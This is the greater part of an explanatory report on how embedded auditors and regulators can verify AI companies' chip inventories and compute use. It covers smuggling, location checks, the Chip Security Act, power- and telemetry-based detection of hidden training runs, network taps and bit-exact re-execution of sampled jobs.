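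| Rented cloud capacity | Runs jobs on chips that belong to someone else | The declaration and the cloud provider's invoices and customer records |
| Subsidiaries | Buys chips through another company that it controls | The parent's inventory and the seller's delivery addresses, or the inventory and the group's accounts |
| Overseas sites | Ships chips to a foreign datacenter and leaves them out | The inventory and the export records, or the foreign site's electricity bills |
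| Stock in transit | Lists chips as on their way for months while using them | The inventory and the carrier's delivery dates |

Broken chips need a strict rule because failures are common. The auditors can keep counting a broken chip as stock until the maker confirms its return or an auditor watches someone destroy it. If a company reported 900 failures in a year but the maker received only 300 chips, the company would have to show where the other 600 went.

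A count of the company's own property misses the chips it rents. The rules should require the company to declare its cloud contracts, and the provider should confirm the sites, chips and hours directly to the auditors. The auditors can check these figures against the company's payments. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a company that paid $50 million bought 25 million chip-hours, or about 2,850 chips running all year. The auditors should record each chip's owner and user separately, so that the provider and its customer don't both count it or both leave it out.

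To cover subsidiaries, the rules can define the auditee as the whole corporate group and anyone who holds chips on its behalf. The group's accounts alone may not reveal a hidden chip purchase. Five thousand chips at $30,000 each cost $150 million, which a company that spends billions on datacenters could record as another expense.

Shavit points out that several companies could also each lend a small fraction of their chips to a shared training run, which would make an audit of any one company less likely to detect it. He proposes sampling from all owners' chips as a single pool. For a world stock of ten million chips, he estimates that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of around 10^25 operations within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. His estimate depends on chips that keep logs of their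 training work, which existing chips don't do. Pooling is less likely among rival companies than among firms under one government's control.

### What chip smuggling shows about sales records

All these comparisons rely on sales records, which can be wrong about where chips end up because some chips are smuggled. US export controls bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers first sell them to a permitted buyer and then move them to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

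Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, reported in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) that the US Justice Department charged three people in March with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. That would buy about 83,000 H100s at $30,000 each. The real number would be lower, because a server costs more than the chips inside it, but it was probably in the tens of thousands. These are accusations, and prosecutors can charge only the smugglers they find, so the case doesn't show what share of sales records is false.

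A chipmaker has good reason to know how many chips it sold and who paid for them, but much less reason to know where they are years later, after they have been resold several times. Auditors can therefore use sales records as evidence of how many chips a company received directly, but they need other evidence of where the chips are now.

An AI company could use similar middlemen to acquire chips secretly, but it would face some extra difficulties. It would have to repair thousands of chips without using the maker's warranty in its own name. Its engineers would also have to hide their connections to the secret cluster from auditors working in the same offices.

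### Looking for undeclared sites

A regulator can look for hidden sites from outside, using sales totals, power contracts, satellite images and customs data. These sources are all imprecise and mainly help auditors decide where to look.

Sales totals limit how many chips could be hidden. If makers sold a million chips in a country and all the declared inventories added up to 960,000, at most 40,000 would be unaccounted for, apart from any that entered by other routes. Some of those would be scrap, exports or chips belonging to small buyers. This comparison works only if nearly all chip owners have to declare their chips. If only six AI companies did, the remainder would be far too large to be useful. Shavit warns that governments may be unable to locate some chips sold years ago.

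**Power contracts** are more useful against a single company. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about 7 megawatts, enough for nearly 6,000 average American homes. A regulator could ask utilities for every contract of that size held by the company, its subsidiaries or its landlords.

An electricity contract shows how much power a site can draw, but not what the power is used for. A company might also have no contract in its name, because it generates its own power or rents space in a datacenter whose owner holds the contract. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a cheat might put a datacenter inside a power plant. They also caution that estimating computation from energy use is imprecise and may reveal only large violations.

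**Satellite images** can show a building, its cooling equipment and deliveries. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a meter across, and that infrared cameras may detect heat from a hidden site. They cite precedents from nuclear inspection. The IAEA uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan visits, and a research group used commercial images to spot new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

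Datacenters are harder to interpret because thousands of them are legal. The amount of cooling equipment on a roof gives a rough idea of how much power the building uses, but an image can't show which chips are inside, who rents them or what they are computing. A large new site in the desert would be easy to spot, but a 7-megawatt cluster could occupy part of a known datacenter without looking unusual. Wasil and colleagues add that someone could hide a datacenter by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water, though a company would find it hard to keep either project secret from its own staff and contractors.

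**Customs data** can reveal chips going to a region that has too few declared sites to use them. A cheat can avoid this check by using older chips or ones made locally. Customs officials can also follow up on individual shipments. In the US State Department's Blue Lantern program, officials check arms exports before granting a license, before shipment and after delivery. Banks could also report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already report suspected money laundering, but shell companies can disguise the buyer.

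Someone may also report the site. Building and running it would involve electricians, delivery drivers and neighbors with no particular loyalty to the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case described by Wasil and colleagues, three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. A similar reward for reporting a hidden cluster would cost nothing until someone found one.

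These checks work much better on a company than on a government, because a government may control the utility, the customs service and the satellite operator.

### Checking location remotely

Some current chips can help show where they are. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a millisecond of the server sending the number, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometers away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

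Nvidia announced a wider compliance program on November 30, 2026, that relies partly on this method. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require non-US "neoclouds" (newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and judges their location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also inspect sites in person, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

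Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether chips are in Singapore or Shenzhen, but not whether they are in a declared datacenter or a nearby warehouse. The article also notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

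For an embedded auditor, location checks would therefore be most useful for overseas sites and for chips that the company lists as in transit. Auditors could also run them daily to find chips that have stopped responding. Such a chip may only be under repair, but the auditors can add it to the next physical inspection. A company that extracted a chip's secret key could respond from somewhere the chip isn't, though it would have to do this for every chip it wanted to hide. In an audit of Nvidia itself, someone else should run the tool.

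The semiconductor industry has been less confident in public about location checks. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia's staff told him the company could track its chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia now requires its customers to use a location tool, so it can hardly maintain that the basic method is infeasible.

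### The Chip Security Act

Those proposed rules are in the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make exporters verify that advanced chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee later approved it 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On December 3, 2026, the last committee chairman who had to consent agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text released on December 8 requires businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within days. The act was not yet law then.

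Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be a periodic on-site inspection or inventory, a reliable company's statement that all the chips are accounted for, a location check based on signal delay, or another method that Commerce accepts. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware, so the rules could apply to existing chip designs.

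The Chip Security Act would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Auditors could compare a company's overseas inventory with this record. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound.

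The timetable is also slow. If the defense bill passed in December 2026 with the June deadlines, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027. Commerce could take until about the end of 2030 to require any improved mechanisms.

Rented chips may become easier to trace sooner. Martin reports that Nvidia plans to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to AI servers. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would make Commerce require licenses for such access. Licensing could leave a record of who uses chips in foreign datacenters, including customers who only rent them.

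However, most of the chips that embedded auditors would count are in the United States, and Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements there. Auditors there would need a separate law or agreement to obtain a company's inventory and its suppliers' sales records.

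## Accounting for what the chips were used for

Once auditors know how many chips a company has, they can calculate how much computing those chips could have done and compare it with the work the company declared. This method, called compute accounting, relies mostly on records kept by the company itself.

### The records a cluster keeps

Operators of large clusters log their work in detail because chips are expensive and often break. When an engineer starts a job, a program called the scheduler assigns chips to it and records the job's owner, start time and end time. While the job runs, other systems monitor the chips and electricity use, and record which files the job reads and saves. Researchers usually also keep an experiment tracker, which stores each run's settings and results, and a code repository, which stores every past version of the software.

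The table shows who typically runs each system. Arrangements differ between companies.

| Record | What it shows | Who usually runs it | How the company could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Which chips each job had, when and for whom | Cluster operations | Rename a job or delete its entry |
| Utilization counters | How busy each chip was | Cluster operations | Alter the monitoring program |
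| Power readings | Electricity used by each rack or building | Facilities staff or the landlord | Edit the database or bypass a meter |
| Storage logs | Files that a job read and saved | Storage team | Delete entries or use an undeclared disk |
| Network logs | Which machines exchanged data, and how much | Network team | Switch logging off for some machines |
| Experiment tracker | Settings, progress and results of each run | Researchers | Leave a run out |
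| Code history | Who changed the software, and how | Researchers and engineers | Rewrite the history or keep a private copy |

The company could edit all of these records, but the edits would have to be consistent with each other. If someone deleted a training run from the scheduler, the power readings would still show thousands of chips under heavy load while the scheduler listed no job for them. The storage logs would also show the run saving its weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so saving its weights every hour would write about 48 terabytes a day.

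Agreement between separately run systems is better evidence than any single log, however detailed. One administrator can probably falsify one log, but falsifying five logs that belong to five teams takes either five accomplices or someone with unusually broad access, and one wrong timestamp could expose the scheme.

The systems must actually be separate, however. If they all send their data to one database that one team controls, that team can edit everything. A monthly usage report compiled from the scheduler's entries can't be used to check the scheduler, because the two will always agree. Auditors should therefore trace each record back to the machine that produced it, and copy it from there as it is written.

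Honest records can also be incomplete. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, a report on the use of a research cluster, says the scheduler recorded that a job had used a GPU but not which model. The cluster had both A40s and H200s, and an H200 is several times as fast, so an auditor could only estimate how much computing a job had done.

### The calculation

The basic formula is:

operations = chips × peak speed × time × utilization

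Utilization here means the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that it achieves. (The standard "GPU utilization" counter measures something else, the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. It can read 100% while the chip works at a small fraction of its peak speed.)

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is about right for an H100. They run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilization:

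100,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the company's declarations explain 95% of this computing, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the unexplained 5% would be enough to train a model above that threshold.

Auditors also need rules about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for closing loopholes that technical ambiguities in this accounting could create. One ambiguity arises because chips often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The company could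 honestly report either number, because the smaller one counts each distinct operation once and the larger one includes the repeats.

Developers can also mislabel their workloads. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that claims to use 80% of a datacenter for inference while using all of it for one large training run. A developer could also declare the stages of a single training run as several unrelated runs. To catch this, auditors can check which weights each run started from and add together any runs that continue from one another.

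### How uncertain utilization limits the method

In the example, each percentage point of utilization corresponds to about 7.8 × 10^24 operations. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations, auditors would have to know the average utilization of 100,000 chips to within about 1.3 percentage points. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software quality, and that there is no simple way to deduce it from outside measurements.

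They describe three ways to do the accounting anyway. The simplest is to assume that the company ran its declared work efficiently. Auditors work out the fewest chip-hours the declared work could have needed, and the company has to explain any use beyond that.

Suppose the company in the example declared 2.8 × 10^26 operations, and the auditors think the best achievable utilization is 45%. The declared work would have needed at least 173 million of the 216 million available chip-hours, which leaves up to 43 million unaccounted for. A company that achieved 45% could have used those hours for a secret run of 7 × 10^25 operations. But a less skilled company that only managed 36% would have spent all 216 million hours on its declared work, and the auditors couldn't distinguish the two companies from this calculation.

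Auditors can narrow the range by re-running a sample of the work and measuring how fast it runs. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping inefficient companies speed up, which would save them money and leave less time unexplained.

The next option is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well this could work against a company that was trying to cheat. The difficulty is that operations don't all cost the same energy. On an Nvidia A100, the cost ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on demanding numbers. A cheat could do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on hidden work. The most that the meter would allow is:

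hidden operations = (declared operations × spread in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle and overhead energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

Even if auditors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic, each operation could have used anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden 8-bit operations could use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so the 1.09 picojoule difference could cover about two hidden operations for each declared one. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

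Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, with both limits combined, a power meter might fail to exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the A100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit. This upper bound assumes that every condition favors the cheat at once. In a test, they hid work equal to 0.41 times capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run.

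Auditors can lower the ceiling to 0.34 by re-running the declared work, but only if they also know the chip's clock speed, and no method for establishing that is ready to use. Further assumptions about what the hidden work is and how much power an idle chip draws lower it to 0.059. The study doesn't establish that this figure holds for the whole cluster in the example, but if it did, about 4.6 × 10^25 hidden operations would still be possible, more than four times the EU's threshold.

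Total electricity use is therefore a poor way to account for what a very large cluster was used for. Auditors will do better to count chip-hours and check that each one shows the activity pattern expected from the declared job.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use electricity differently. Inference only runs data forward through the model. Training also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. The chip's memory speed limits the update, so power dips briefly during it. In a large cluster, thousands of chips also pause together to exchange results, often about once a second. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that large training runs, unlike inference, cause repeated power swings across a whole facility.

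The lowest-overhead way to look for these patterns is to use readings the chips already provide. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their dataset has 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on runs left out of its training data. It wrongly labeled 3.06% of the non-training work as training.

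Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the last round, when the evaders could study how the classifier worked, it caught only 43–87% of disguises of a kind that was new to it. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips at once, which is encouraging for audits of large runs because they always use many chips. All these results assume that nobody can forge the readings, but on existing hardware the company controls the software that reports them.

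An auditor's own sensor avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The classifier caught at least 99% of three disguises it had not been trained on, and 48–88% of the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in current during the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

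Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only what the declared work looks like and flagged anything different, so nobody has to guess how a company might disguise its training. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson mixed into inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

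The weakness of this approach is the baseline recording. If auditors forget to record one kind of legitimate work, they usually notice because the monitor raises constant alarms. But if the company secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to ignore training and raise no alarm. As little as 90 seconds of training in the recordings used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one form of disguised training. Auditors should therefore control what the chip runs while they record.

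Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job, but a building needs only a few power meters. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training in the power use of an entire facility. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. A small model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

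These figures come from simulated power data because datacenters rarely publish real measurements, and public datasets only partly fill the gap. The *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* from NLR, a US government laboratory, contains real readings from training and inference jobs, taken five or ten times a second, but its profiles of whole facilities are simulated. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that a battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm without slowing the training, and that some legitimate work, such as answering a large batch of questions offline, has a similar rhythm.

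### Reinforcement learning and other mixed work

Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training. A model generates answers, a program scores them, and a training job updates the weights. Most of the computing can go into generating the answers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a hypothetical developer that spends 95% of its computing on generating answers and 5% on the updates. Even a perfect workload classifier would label 95% of that run's computing as inference.

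None of the four classification studies lists reinforcement learning of language models among its workloads, so their accuracy may not carry over to it. The closest test is Kimpson's, which alternated training and inference on one chip, but a company may run them on separate chips. *Characterization of high-resolution AI data center training workloads* provides open recordings of 72 training sessions, some of them reinforcement learning, which researchers could use as a starting point.

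For now, auditors will learn more from where the data goes than from how the chips behave. Answers for customers leave the datacenter, while answers for reinforcement learning go to a scoring program and then to a training job. Chips generating answers for reinforcement learning also have to load new weights frequently, whereas chips serving customers can use the same weights for weeks. Storage and network logs should show both differences, unless the company has altered the logs.

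The rules also have to specify whether generating the answers a model learns from counts as training. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to update a model and 3.8 × 10^25 to generate the answers used for those updates. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, the run is at a fifth of the threshold if only the updates count, but at four times the threshold if both count. Counting both seems right, because the model could not have improved without the answers. Counting only the updates would also give companies a reason to shift computing from updates to generation to stay under the limit.

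### What staff can add

Someone who edits every log still can't change what their coworkers remember, and large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who maintain the datacenters. A secret project, however, would try to involve fewer people.

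Interviews work best when the questions are specific. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the declarations that relate to their own work and asking whether they are accurate. An engineer who had spent months on an undeclared model would notice that it was missing. Auditors could also ask several people separately about the same job, or ask technicians which rooms were busiest in a given week. The technicians may not know what the chips were computing, in which case they would have no reason to lie about which rooms were busy.

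A whistleblower channel needs to hide who used it. Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send all relevant employees to the auditors' office for private visits of equal length, so that managers can't tell who reported something. A regulator that pays rewards should pay only for reports that other evidence confirms, or it will attract false accusations.

Experts disagree about how reliable this evidence is. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programs likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure that they would work against a small, loyal group. Neither report gives a detection rate, which would be hard to calculate. For example, whistleblowers' tips contributed to roughly $2 billion or more in fines by the US securities regulator in 2023, but nobody knows how many violations went unreported.

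A tip that names a job, a date or a machine is a good reason to investigate, because auditors can check it against the logs. Fifty interviews in which nobody reports anything are only weak evidence that the company is honest. Such evidence may become weaker, since Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people AI development needs, leaving fewer who could report a violation.

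### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose a company runs a million jobs in a year and ten of them are violations. An automatic check that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest jobs will flag about ten violations and about 1,000 honest jobs. Only about 1% of the flagged jobs will be real violations, because honest jobs outnumber violations by 100,000 to one.

One auditor spending two hours on each flag would need about a year to investigate them all. A second check on the flagged jobs can greatly reduce this work, depending on how accurate and independent it is.

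| Checks used | Violations flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Chance that a flag is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Adding an independent check that is just as accurate | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |
| Adding an independent check that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | 8.9 | 50 | 15% |
| Adding a check that catches 99% but repeats half the first check's false alarms | 9.8 | 500 | 2% |

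In the last row, the second check is good at catching violations but makes many of the same mistakes as the first. This could easily happen if both were programs reading the same scheduler log, since one mislabeled maintenance job would cause both to make the same mistake. Comparing power readings with the scheduler's entries would be much more independent of checking the code, because the two checks fail for different reasons.

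Requiring two checks to agree also lets some violations through. In the third row, the weaker check misses one of the ten. Auditors should therefore first investigate the jobs that both checks flag, and then a random sample of those that only one flags.

Auditors can also ignore small jobs. If all ten violations were among the 10,000 largest jobs, checking only those would produce about ten false flags instead of 1,000. The company could respond by splitting a large job into small ones, so auditors should combine jobs that share an owner, a dataset or a set of weights before applying the size cutoff.

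Most published error rates are worse than this. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06% applied to whole jobs, a million jobs would produce more than 30,000 false flags. Kimpson reported one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Auditors should therefore combine a classifier's label with other evidence about a job before anyone investigates.

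### What to do about a discrepancy

Auditors and the regulator should agree in advance on how large a gap triggers each response, so they don't have to argue about it under pressure. In the 100,000-chip example, 10^25 operations is 3.2% of the total, so auditors need to start asking questions at gaps well below 3%. They also need to keep a running total of small gaps, as with missing chips, because an unexplained 1% each quarter would add up to 1.2 × 10^25 operations after a year.

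A reasonable procedure has five steps, mostly adapted from the options that Baker and colleagues list for ambiguous findings:

1. Preserve the records. Auditors order sealed copies of the relevant logs, code and messages before they ask about the discrepancy.
2. Ask the company to explain. There will usually be an ordinary reason, such as a crashed job that kept its chips reserved or two machines whose clocks disagree. The company should have a few days to answer and should have to supply evidence.
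3. Inspect. If the answer is unsatisfactory, auditors concentrate on that cluster or team. They re-run more of its jobs, interview more of its staff and recount its chips. International nuclear inspectors do something similar when they take a fresh inventory of a site, which is slow and expensive.
4. Escalate to the regulator, which can approve wider access to code and messages. In an emergency it could order the company to switch off the suspect cluster during the investigation. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so this should require strong evidence of an immediate danger.
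5. Impose a penalty. This is for the regulator or a court to decide, after the company has had a chance to reply.

Some discrepancies will remain ambiguous even after an inspection. If these had no consequences, a company could carry out a large violation as a series of small, ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties in such cases. For a company that seems careless rather than dishonest, the first penalty could be an order to keep better records and a higher fee to cover the cost of the extra auditing. If the same kind of gap reappeared after the company had fixed its records, carelessness would be a much less convincing explanation.

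## Measuring independently of the company's own records

Agreement between logs means little if one person at the company can edit them all. Auditors who suspect this need readings that don't pass through the company's software, and they can get some by adding equipment to clusters that are already running. A power meter is the simplest example, but calculations by Kimpson and colleagues show how much hidden work it could miss. Auditors can learn more by recording network traffic, repeating jobs and having the chips report which software they are running. On machines meant only for inference, auditors can also make training too slow to be worthwhile.

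### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without disturbing it. On an optical cable, the tap can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, so that 5–10% of the light goes to the auditors and the rest continues to its destination. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) compares three places to install taps.

| Where | What a tap would see | How much it could record | Estimated share of datacenter cost |
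|---|---|---|---|
| Lines leaving the building | Customers' questions, the model's answers and engineers' commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Training data, and weights that jobs load or save | A hash of everything | 0.3–0.5% |
| Network between groups of chips | Intermediate results of training and inference | A random sample | 0.2–1.5% |

The costs differ because the amounts of traffic differ. A unit of 256 H100-class chips answering questions at full capacity sends less than 1 gigabit a second out of the building, but its links to other units can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second, which is too much to store in full. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to pick one link at a time at random. This would record about 0.01% of the traffic, and the company couldn't predict which part.

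For a site with 200,000 chips, equipment for the outside lines would cost about $885,000, even if those lines carried 100 times as much traffic as Cankaya expects. These estimates come from price lists and data sheets, not from an installed system. But the German stock exchange, where people have reasons to hide what they did, already uses dozens of similar devices to copy and timestamp its traffic.

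#### Storing fingerprints instead of data

A company won't want outsiders to keep copies of its customers' conversations. In the retrofit system that Cankaya proposes for rival states, the auditors therefore receive only hashes:

1. The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets and sends the hashes to the auditors.
2. The company gets a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can confirm that the tap sends nothing else. It keeps the original data.
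3. The auditors later pick some hashes at random and demand the matching data.
4. The company puts the data into a small, isolated checking cluster inside its own building, with the settings needed to repeat the job.
5. The checking cluster hashes the data again, repeats the job and reports only whether everything matches.

The company can't alter the data after step 1, because even a small change would produce a different hash. If it can't supply matching data, it fails the check. If the data match but the repeated job gives a different result, the company may have lied about the settings or the equipment may be faulty, so the auditors have to investigate.

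Rival states don't trust each other's computers, so Cankaya's checking cluster contains at least three separate sets, one for each side and one for a third party, and releases a result only when the sets agree. An audit of a company could probably manage with one set owned by the regulator, as long as the company can inspect it and limit what it sends out. The company could still reasonably worry that someone had designed a tap to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides have examined, with physical limits on how much data the taps can send.

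Cankaya calls the system a working draft and invites experts to find mistakes in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four colleagues, gives a more detailed design for one part, a gateway device for the lines leaving the building. An ordinary tap could miss a message hidden in the timing of packets or in technical fields that normally hold arbitrary numbers. The gateway overwrites those fields with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random values, so neither can use them to send a message.

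The company would have to store all the traffic in case the auditors asked for it. For 100,000 chips, that could be 1,260 petabytes a year, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, which is under 1% of the cost of such a site. The estimate assumes very wasteful storage, so the true figure could be far lower. The team has so far only simulated the device in software, at a small fraction of the required speed, and expects a hardware demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

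Even with this gateway, a company could leak a lot of data through the model's answers. Because of small numerical differences between runs, a checker must tolerate some mismatches, and the company could use that tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit in each token, or word fragment. With 200,000 chips answering at full capacity, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An employee could carry the model out on a disk faster than that, so the gateway is worth installing only where guards control everything else that leaves the building.

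#### Where taps can't see

Many links inside a rack are copper, which a glass splitter can't tap. Copying their traffic would need help from the maker of the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects that manufacturing couldn't start for at least a year. This matters little for Nvidia's 72-chip racks, because a large training run has to span many of them. But Google can connect more than 9,000 of its own chips in one "pod", and a whole frontier training run could fit inside one pod without crossing a tap on the links between pods. Google's links within a pod are also hard to split optically, so auditors of a pod would depend on the outside lines and the storage network.

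Taps may also make a network less reliable. Fast optical links have little margin for signal loss, and Cankaya concludes from measurements at Meta that even a small loss of light would cause more failures across a large fleet. Since a failed link can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips, a company could reasonably insist on a trial before allowing splitters on its internal network.

Encryption is usually a smaller problem, because the company holds the keys and can hand them over after a session ends. Confidential computing is an exception because it hides the keys even from the company.

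### Re-execution

The checking cluster can give a clear verdict only if an honestly reported job produces exactly the same result twice. In practice the results often differ slightly, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

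An AI chip splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the chip is busy than when it is not, and occasionally a different word in the answer.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether these differences are random and found that they mostly aren't. Under the same conditions, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same model. The only exceptions came from a few routines, used for compressed AI models, that add numbers in whatever order parallel calculations finish.

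To repeat a job exactly, auditors need to know the chip model, the exact weights, how the company divided the model among its chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the company needs to log only one extra number per step. Auditors don't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips, and in its main tests, on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, its results matched the chips' results in every bit.

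The alternative is software that adds numbers in the same order at any batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, wrote such software in 2025, but it reduced a system's output by about 20%. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the version it uses in its V4 model. If that holds for other developers' systems, lost output is no longer much of an objection.

However, removing the effect of batch size also removes a way to detect undeclared requests. If a company processed undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones, the larger batch could change the rounding in the declared answers, and auditors who reran the declared requests would notice. A regulator might therefore prefer companies to keep their ordinary software and log the batch size.

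#### How small the checking cluster can be

Auditors need to repeat only a random sample of jobs. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, no matter how many records there are, by the formula used for counting chips. Suppose each request involves 6,000 tokens and the model uses 100 billion parameters per token. Cankaya calculates that repeating 3,200 requests would take about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in under three hours. Cankaya's slower program would need about 30 ordinary processors for a day.

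The auditors should draw the sample from the tap's hashes rather than the company's list of jobs, since the company could leave a job off its list. Sampling is unlikely to catch rare violations. If one record in ten million were false, 3,200 checks would have only a 0.03% chance of finding it. Successfully repeating a job shows that the declared job was genuine, but not that the chips ran nothing else the rest of the time, so auditors still need to account for chip-hours.

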